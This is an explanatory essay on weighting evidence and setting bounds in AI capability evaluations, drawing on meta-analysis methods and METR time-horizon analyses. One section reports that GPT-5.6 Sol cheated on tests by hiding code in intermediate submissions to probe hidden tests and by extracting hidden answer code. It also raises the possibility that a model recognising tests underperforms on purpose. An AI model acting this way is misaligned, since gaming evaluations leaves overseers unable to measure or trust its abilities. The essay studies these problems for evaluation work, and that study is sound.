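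For each study, they first described a flawless version that asked the same question. Internal biases are differences between the real study and this ideal one, such as comparing treated women with women from an earlier decade. External biases are differences between the ideal study and the question policymakers want answered, such as a different dose. In the four-run example, a fault that cut off the model's test results would cause an internal bias if the harness was meant to deliver them. A harness that worked as designed but offered fewer tools than real users have would cause an external bias.

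Four assessors (the four researchers themselves) read the studies and agreed on a checklist of possible biases. Each then worked alone, marking a range for every bias that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as not. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones. If the ranges imply that a study's total bias has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the study reported an estimate *y* with sampling variance *s*², the adjusted study has

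estimate *y* − *μ*, variance *s*² + *σ*².

Another term covers any differences between studies that the assessors failed to explain. When a bias grows with the size of the treatment effect, as the bias from a low dose does, the method adjusts for it by multiplying instead of subtracting.

The adjustment changed the combined odds ratio from 0.28, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.46, to 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. (An odds ratio is the odds of the bad outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.) The estimate hardly changed, but its variance on the log scale almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision. Adjusting for the biases that don't depend on the treatment effect nearly doubled its standard error, for the same reason that doubt about the harness matters more with 400 runs than with four.

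The British body that had assessed the injections relied mainly on a combined analysis of the two studies it considered most relevant, which were also the two that the full adjustment affected most. Choosing the best studies and trusting them completely is also a form of weighting, in which the chosen studies get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2012) later used assessors who knew the treatment and included ten studies in *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*. Their adjustment moved the odds ratio from 0.25 to 0.31, which made the treatment look slightly worse, whereas the earlier adjustment had made it look slightly better. The direction of a correction can therefore depend on who makes it and which studies it covers. Both adjusted results still strongly favoured the injections.

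AI evaluators could copy another method from the 2012 paper when nobody has run the system with the right tools. Assessors rated seven dosing schedules on a scale from 0 (no better than ordinary care) to 1 (prevents every case during pregnancy). Studies had tested five of the seven. The researchers fitted a relationship between the ratings and the measured results for those five, then used it to predict the results of the other two. They estimated an 83% probability that one of the untested schedules was the most effective of the three licensed in Britain. Similarly, experts could rate seven harnesses, evaluators could run a model in five of them, and the fit would predict its success rate in the other two. The prediction would use the experts' ranking of the harnesses, with the runs determining how ratings convert to success rates.

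A simpler approach is to fix a study's weight by its type. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5, and case series 0.2. Such weights are quick to apply and hard to manipulate. But they account only for the size of a bias, and Turner and colleagues criticise quality scores partly because they ignore its direction.

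Many medical guidelines use a rating system called GRADE instead of numerical weights for relevance. Its users rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and lower the rating if the patients or treatments differ from those in question. GRADE also has rules for combining direct evidence, from trials that compare two treatments with each other, and indirect evidence, such as trials that compare each of them with a third. According to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, the combined estimate normally takes the higher of the two certainty ratings. When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, *A network meta-analysis on the effectiveness and safety of acupuncture* kept the combined estimate only if both had the same rating, and then lowered its rating. If the ratings differed, it used only the more certain evidence.

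A check for conflict would be useful, because the Beta calculation averages its inputs however badly they disagree. One success in four runs is easily compatible with a panel estimate of 60% weighted as ten runs, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 26% of the time. With 100 successes in 400 runs, that probability falls to about 2%. The evaluator should then look for the cause of the gap before averaging, and in this example the harness is the obvious candidate.

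### Letting the data set the weight

The fractions in the Beta calculation have a formal name. In 2000, Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior for drug trials that borrow data from earlier trials. It takes the probability of the old data under each possible success rate and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) describes the two extremes, where 0 discards the old data and 1 counts them equally with the new. For six successes and four failures and a power of one fifth, the calculation is

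[*p*^6 × (1 − *p*)^4]^(1/5) = *p*^1.2 × (1 − *p*)^0.8,

which is the 1.2 successes and 0.8 failures that went into the third row of the table.

Letting the data choose the power, so that agreement between the sources leads to more borrowing and disagreement to less, works badly with only two sources. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, studied two trials of a drug for infectious diarrhoea, in which the recorded outcome occurred in 70.9% and 71.5% of patients given the drug. They started with every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely and updated on the data. Although the trials agreed almost perfectly, the distribution of weights hardly changed. Pawel and colleagues proved that even unlimited data in exact agreement would raise the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6.

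Disagreement has a stronger effect. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) cites a proof that, as the data accumulate, any discrepancy drives the estimated weight to zero. The method can therefore sharply reduce the weight of a source that disagrees but hardly raise the weight of one that agrees. Pawel and colleagues suggest that this is because learning the weight depends on the number of data sets. Comparing two data sets gives only one observation of how much such sources differ, however many patients each contains. An evaluator with one panel and one batch of runs has the same problem.

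With more than two sources, a hierarchical model can do better. It treats the true success rates on related tasks as draws from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution along with the individual rates. The more the tasks differ, the more each task's estimate depends on its own runs rather than on results from the other tasks.

On the log-odds scale, suppose related tasks have an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the result for one task has sampling variance *s*². The model's estimate for that task is approximately

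*B* × (the task's own result) + (1 − *B*) × *μ*, where *B* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *s*²).

Suppose the evaluator in the example has also run the model on ten similar week-long tasks, in the same harness, with an average success rate of 50%. The four-run result has log-odds of −1.10 and *s*² of 1.33. The evaluator estimates *σ*² by taking the variance of the results on the ten tasks and subtracting the variance expected from chance in the runs. If the observed variance is 0.75 and chance accounts for 0.5, *σ*² is 0.25. Then *B* is 0.16, and the estimate for the task moves from 25% to 46%, close to the average. If the observed variance is instead 4.5, *σ*² is 4 and *B* is 0.75, so the estimate moves only to 30%. The weight is calculated from the results, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the ten tasks are similar enough to include.

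AISI has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues that hierarchical models give usable estimates with fewer than 20 results per group, where conventional tests become unreliable. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because most were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance to be midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both.

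The choice of starting assumptions still matters when there are few groups. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that makes a spread between domains above 0.2 in log-odds unlikely, but their thousands of answers easily overrode it. If an evaluator used the same model for a task with four runs and the estimated spread *σ* was 0.1, the task's own result would get less than 1% of the weight. Two domains also provide very little evidence about how much domains differ in general, the difficulty Pawel and colleagues describe.

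Hierarchical models and power priors are closely related. *ANPP* (2024), which extends the power prior to several earlier trials, credits Chen and Ibrahim with linking the weight to the spread in a hierarchical model. For bell-shaped estimates, an evaluator can use this link to convert a weight into a typical error. If the panel's estimate has a variance of 0.42 and the evaluator gives it a weight of one fifth, its effective variance is five times as large. The extra variance is 1.67, which implies that the panel typically misses by about 1.3 in log-odds for reasons its stated uncertainty doesn't cover. An answer of 60% could easily mean a true rate of 29% or 85%. People who have no view on whether one fifth is the right weight may well have a view on whether the panel misses by that much.

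If the same panel had estimated ten earlier systems, and evaluators had later measured those systems with good tools, the panel's errors would show how many runs its opinion is worth. At a success rate near 60%, errors with a standard deviation of 0.65 in log-odds would justify counting the panel's opinion as ten runs, and a standard deviation of 1 would justify counting it as about four. If the errors were consistently in one direction, evaluators would also need to shift the panel's estimate to correct for them.

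### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding the counts is valid only if the panel and the runs are independent sources. Suppose the experts had seen the four runs before answering 60%. Their six successes and four failures would already include the one success and three failures observed in the runs, so the combined estimate should stay at 60%. Adding the runs again lowers it to 50% and makes the interval slightly narrower than it should be. Asking the panel before showing it the runs avoids this, as does showing it the runs and leaving them out of the calculation.

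Several experts who have read the same benchmark table cause a larger error. Suppose five experts each say 60%, each apparently worth ten runs. Treated as independent, they count as 30 successes and 20 failures. With the four runs added, the estimate is 57%, with an interval from 44% to 70%. But if all five mainly reasoned from the same scores, four of them added little. When *E* estimates have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth only

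*E*/(1 + (*E* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.75, the five experts are worth 1.25, or 12.5 runs in place of 50. The combined estimate is then 52%, and the interval runs from 28% to 74%, nearly twice as wide. Recruiting more experts wouldn't help much, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.33. The evaluator would do better to find one expert who works from different evidence, such as the records of the runs of similar models.

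Turner and colleagues had the same problem with the Rhesus studies, where three papers compared different treated women with the same control group. In 2009 they kept only the first paper. In 2012 they included all three in most analyses and checked the result without the later two. They also warn that even their tripled variance may be too small, because the biases of different studies are probably correlated and their method ignores this.

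Repeated judgements by one person raise a similar difficulty. In *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, the same experts assessed each system several times, so the researchers used a hierarchical model to avoid treating one expert's repeated ratings as if they came from different experts.

### Opinions in numerical form

Critics object that the weights are opinions, and that writing "one fifth" makes a guess look like a measurement. The evaluator can't determine from the four runs or the 60% whether to count the panel as ten runs or as two. An evaluator who wants a reassuring result can also try several weights and publish the one that gives it. Some reviewers who have tried formal weighing found it of little direct use.

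Supporters accept that the weights are opinions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that people can criticize an assumption once it is stated, and that a flat prior is often a worse assumption, since evaluators usually know something about how a model will do before they test it. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at data, to see whether it implies anything absurd. Ji makes a similar point about conventional statistics, where planners choose a sample size by guessing how large an effect will be and then leave the guess out of the analysis.

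Evaluators can check whether the choice of weights changes the decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the success rate were probably above 20%. Under the four weightings that use both sources, the probability that it is above 20% is 99%, 80%, more than 99% and 82%, in the order of the table, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree to add the safeguards. If the threshold were a 50% success rate, the probabilities would be 50%, 24%, 62% and 37%. The decision would then depend on the weights, and the evaluator should say so.

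Sensitivity analysis can also show where better evidence would resolve a disagreement. If the evaluator did ten runs with good tools and six succeeded, the four estimates would range from 51% to 57%, instead of from 37% to 54%. The analysis can also trace a disagreement to its source. When Turner and colleagues repeated their 2009 analysis with each assessor's opinions separately, three of the four odds ratios were 0.25 or 0.26 and the other was 0.31, and most of that difference came from one study. Turner and colleagues prefer to publish separate results where assessors genuinely disagree.

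Setting the weights in advance guards against choosing them to get a convenient result. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, whose summary covers borrowing from earlier trials. Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance*, written for drug companies, reports that the draft tells them to choose how much to discount borrowed results before seeing those results. An AI evaluator could likewise fix the weights after describing the harness and the panel but before learning either the panel's answer or the number of successes.

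But a sensitivity analysis varies only the assumptions that someone thought to include. All the weightings in the table leave out the shift for the weak harness, and trying more weightings would not reveal that the runs need one. A result can therefore look robust under every plausible weighting when all the versions share an error.

### Calculations that evaluators publish

Published calculations of AI capability mostly use either run results or expert inference, but not both. HiBayES pools results across tasks and benchmarks, and its second demonstration data set, from a benchmark for AI assistants, has only ten runs per task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the same kind of model to check whether evaluators who stop early would reach the same conclusions as they would from the full 2,000 trials. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) comes closer to the Beta calculation. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution,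 which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes, and it lets evaluators include earlier evidence in the starting counts when they can justify it.

SaferAI's risk models do the other half, expert inference, and use runs only as the benchmark scores on which the experts base their estimates. In the four-run example, this would be like telling the panel about the runs and reporting its answer, which avoids counting the runs twice but doesn't show how much weight the experts gave them.

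*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a toolkit for small AI evaluations, chooses conventional methods over Bayesian ones, even though one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of the Bayesian approach. It considers the usual practice of reporting no uncertainty a much greater risk than choosing the wrong approach.

The WeirdML time horizons combine real runs with estimated human times. The benchmark's creator didn't weight the language models' estimates against his own, but he published the results under both. The choice of estimates affected the horizons far more than the doubling time.

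## The case for stating a bound instead of a single figure

Publishing results under several sets of assumptions is honest, but many readers will remember only one of the numbers. Supporters of bounds think evaluators should start from the decision the estimate will inform. If a developer will add safeguards whenever a model's success rate exceeds 20%, it only needs to know whether the rate is above 20%, since 48% and 57% would lead to the same decision.

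A bound can also hold when bias makes an estimate badly wrong. With 100 successes in 400 runs in the weak harness, the interval ran from 21% to 30%. The observed 25% is probably much too low as an estimate of the success rate with good tools. But if good tools wouldn't make the model worse, its success rate with them is at least about 21%. That is enough to decide about safeguards without a panel, a correction or any weights. The upper end of the interval isn't a bound on the rate with good tools, which could be far above 30%.

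Supporters also worry that people quote weak figures without their caveats. Newsroom America cites MIT Technology Review's view that readers often misinterpreted METR's original time-horizon chart because its measures are complex. METR has had to explain on its tracker that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its policy is to publish a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind, but in June 2026 it had three estimates for one model and wouldn't stand behind any of them.

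### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such runs:

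| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The longest of these intervals ends at more than five years of full-time work. When METR excluded the cheating runs, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

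A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving it out assumes the model would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. So 11.3 and 270 hours are rough limits on the estimate METR would have obtained from an honest model of the same ability, and they are too far apart to be much use.

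The same choice mattered far less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of the model's 385 runs, and counting those 14 as successes raised its horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For Sol, it changed the result by a factor of more than 20, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

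### From three readings to one judgement

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Its argument can be set out like this:

1. Sol's scores on other benchmarks are not far above those of the best existing models.
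2. Those scores reflect what Sol can do on software and research tasks.
3. The long-term trend in AI capabilities makes a large jump unlikely.
4. Sol is therefore not significantly beyond the state of the art on such tasks.
5. Models at the state of the art cannot fully automate AI research.
6. Sol therefore can't either.

METR cites the scores and the trend and states both conclusions. The argument also needs premises that METR leaves implicit, about what the scores reflect and what existing models can do.

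The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions in response. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks or give the scores, so readers can't use it to check this premise.

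Sol may also have cheated on those benchmarks. Whether this weakens the argument depends on how OpenAI scored them. Undetected cheating would have raised Sol's scores, so if they were still unremarkable, its real ability was probably even lower. But if OpenAI counted cheating as failure, the scores may understate Sol's ability for the same reason that the 11.3-hour figure may.

Other faults would make every score too low. If existing models already score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can't show how much better a new model is. A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. According to Transformer, Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have been less likely to mention them when it did.

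The trend is independent of OpenAI's scores, but it contains no information about Sol. It predicts how a typical new model will perform, and the prediction would be the same if Sol had jumped far ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly such a prediction can fail. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for the best model in January, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

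The trend may also have been changing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the speed-up is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. An evaluator who fits a trend to public models could therefore miss it.

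The trend was good evidence against the highest reading, 270 hours. METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in March, and Sol came three months later. If horizons double every four months, going from 16 to 270 hours takes about 16 months, and at twice that pace it still takes eight. The trend is less useful for choosing between 11 and 71 hours, particularly since Mythos Preview's horizon could have been well above 16.

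Later results suggest that METR was probably right about Sol. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week. A 270-hour horizon would have put Sol almost seven times higher than a newer and stronger OpenAI model. OpenAI's own classifications also support METR's judgement. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company later classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model at High for self-improvement, the level below Critical, and judged that GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. However, a correct conclusion about Sol doesn't show that the same argument would have detected a real jump.

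A judgement relative to the state of the art also goes out of date. Ten successive models could each be only slightly better than the last, and the tenth could still be dangerous. Each new assessment therefore needs fresh evidence that existing models can't automate AI research, however small the latest improvement.

### Why tests give lower bounds

One legitimate success proves a system can do a task under at least some conditions. A failure could mean that the system can't do it, or that the harness was weak, the budget too small or the prompt unclear. Repeated failures put an upper limit on the success rate, but only for the set-up the evaluator used.

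Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) formally model this asymmetry in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity. A system has a true level *Y*, and the evaluator reports the highest level at which any test detects a danger. In this model, tests aimed above *Y* never detect a danger, so the reported level can be too low but never too high.

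The quality of the tests is a function *r*(*u*), the rate at which tests around level *u* detect a system that has reached that level. For the reported level to be *y* or lower, every test between *y* and *Y* has to miss. In a small step of width d*u*, the chance of missing is 1 − *r*(*u*)d*u*. Multiplying these chances over all the steps from *y* to *Y* gives

P(reported level ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *Y*.

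Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the system's true level is 8, and *r* is 0.5 everywhere. The reported level will be about 2 points too low on average. If a government wants to know when a system passes level 6, there is a 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, chance that the tests will detect that this one has. If nobody has built tests above level 7, that chance falls to 39% and the average error grows to about 3 points. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

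An evaluator can also use the formula to look for an upper bound. Suppose the tests give a level of 6. If the true level were *Y*, the probability of a result of 6 or lower would be e^(−0.5(*Y* − 6)), which falls to 5% only when *Y* is 12. Level 12 is off the scale, so the result doesn't exclude any level on it. If *r* were 2 instead of 0.5, the same result would exclude levels above 7.5. The upper bound therefore depends on how sensitive the tests are, which the evaluator can't learn from the result and has to estimate from systems whose true level is known by other means, or by judgement. Bova and colleagues expect that sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately.

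Sol's cheating is a problem even for the lower bound. The model assumes that a system never passes a test above its true level, but a system that copies the answer can pass such a test. If evaluators count such runs as successes, the highest level detected could be too high.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The "at least" reflects the limit of what METR's suite can reliably measure, as it has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer. The statistical lower limit is 8.5 hours, which is the better figure for someone who needs a cautious bound.

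The wording also leaves out what METR knew about the upper end. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That estimate is compatible with "at least 16 hours" but well above the top of METR's interval. METR also thought its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, which gives a loose upper bound.

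### What an upper bound has to assume

METR tried to set an explicit upper bound in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether OpenAI could, within six months, develop a model able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control. In an earlier report, METR had argued that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create these risks, and had defined incremental as a step no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR acknowledged that defining the step by its effect on capability risks circularity, so it decided to use a fixed period from then on.

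METR first resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's time horizons and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR moved the model's starting date back 60 days, because OpenAI could have had a similarly capable model internally before the release, and projected each sample forward. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours.

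METR inferred low risk from the 20-hour figure by treating benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because in its experience AI systems rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks. It also argued that a tenfold speed-up would need almost full automation, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

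This premise doesn't contradict the claim that tests give lower bounds, because a weak harness lowers a score and tidy tasks raise it. An evaluator can treat the score as an upper bound only if the tidy tasks have the larger effect. Naam offers some support for this in research work. The length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The premise is less likely to hold for well-defined goals such as breaking into a particular program.

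METR also assumed that the model wasn't hiding its abilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance greatly, and that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. It relied on OpenAI's statements for several of these assumptions without independently verifying them.

METR checked some of its choices by making them less favourable to its conclusion. Counting cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks raised the model's horizon to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. This is a good way to test a bound because it works without deciding which choice is right. A bound on Sol's horizon would have failed the same test, because one choice alone moved the estimate beyond 270 hours.

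METR's March 2026 estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview was above the 13 hours and 25 minutes projected for April. This doesn't refute the projection, because it covered only OpenAI's models and METR had changed its task suite in between. But it means that a 97.5th percentile calculated from one developer's past progress was too low for the industry as a whole. METR could not reliably tell from its suite whether Mythos Preview had also passed 20 hours.

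### Acting on what nobody can rule out

OpenAI used a bound in the opposite direction for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI stated that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

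"Cannot rule out" meant that Astra's plausible range of ability extended past the threshold, and OpenAI acted on that alone. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected the model itself more strongly, and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

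On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

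Successes like these can raise a lower bound to the threshold. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few.

The precaution caused OpenAI some delay, and would have caused the same delay if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. Applied strictly, the rule would also restrict any model that nobody had tested well, since poor tests rule out very little. But that gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. If a developer adds safeguards only after someone proves that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer benefits from weak tests, because they are less likely to find one.

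### Whether a verbal bound hides the weights

People who prefer an explicit calculation object to phrases such as "not significantly beyond the state of the art" because readers can't tell how large a difference would be significant, or how much METR relied on OpenAI's scores and how much on the trend.

Supporters of verbal bounds reply that numerical weights can be too arbitrary to help. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Two members of the team weighed its evidence by considering whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, a comparison that can be written as a ratio of two probabilities.

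The reviewers chose not to give such numbers in their main text and instead used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The probabilities were highly subjective, and the evidence overlapped, so multiplying the ratios would have counted some of it twice. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful.

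Their experience is a reason to do the exercise even if nobody publishes the numbers. It is weaker support for verbal categories, since someone who calls evidence "moderate" is still making a subjective judgement and must still allow for overlap. It also comes from two people working on one safety case.

The objection applies to vague wording more than to bounds. METR's bound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a number, a percentile and a list of assumptions, so a reader who expected a breakthrough knew which part to reject. For Sol, METR published all three readings alongside its verbal judgement. Readers can see from them that Sol is probably above a threshold of four hours under every scoring rule, but that whether it is above 40 hours depends on the rule.

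In the four-run example, the evaluator could report that the model's success rate with good tools is at least about 1%, assuming better tools don't lower it. The report could add that the runs set no upper limit on that rate. A developer with a 20% threshold would then have to decide whether to add safeguards before anyone has tested the model with those tools.

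## Can unrepresentative runs be corrected?

That developer's decision would be easier if someone could convert the result from the weak harness into a success rate with good tools. The five views disagree on two questions, and one is whether such conversions work. People who favour an explicit calculation need them to work at least roughly. Supporters of repeated runs would rather build a better test, and supporters of bounds try to reach a decision without a conversion.

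METR's time horizon is a good test case because METR has publicly varied the assumptions behind it. In March 2026, METR published an analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The model was therefore closest to the limit of the task suite, and its estimate depended most on assumptions.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR assumes that a system's chance of success on a task depends on how long the task takes a skilled human:

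P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel, so the predicted success rate is σ(0), or 50%.

The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. For this data, METR typically ran each system eight times on every task, then chose the *h* and *β* that made the observed results most probable. To keep large families from counting too much, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

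To get an interval, METR draws families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to each new sample and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate *p*. Setting the probability to *p* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

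The 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.8, this is 12 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. With a shallower slope of 0.6, it is only 1.2 hours, which is close to METR's estimate of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

### What moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's standard fit gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but other reasonable choices gave much shorter horizons. The table's two figures for a shared slope follow from percentages METR published.

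| Change to the data or the curve | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Remove the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Remove the public tasks and use the same slope for all models | about 5 hours 45 minutes |

The nine-hour result is odd because the altered data describe a model that is strictly better than Opus 4.6, yet its horizon is three hours shorter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, so it predicts only about 98% success on a one-minute task but stays above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and it predicts more than 99% success on a one-minute task. The 80% horizon almost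 doubles, to over two hours.

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including simple moving averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR also checked how well each method predicted results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted them best, which suggests that a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% shorter than the standard curve does.

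Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, a smaller effect than that of some of the choices above.

Descriptions and solutions are public for about 15% of the suite, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A model could have seen these in training, so an evaluator might well leave them out. Removing them changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate on one RE-Bench task rose from 0% to 100%, and on three others it rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.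 METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems. If so, a handful of tasks of one type added almost five hours to its horizon.

METR concludes that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than anything else, including the choice of curve. It often extends the interval by a factor of two in each direction. All the horizons in the table lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does.

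The choice of tasks also affects trends. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those of newer models rose. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks their spread of difficulty probably differs slightly from that of the old ones.

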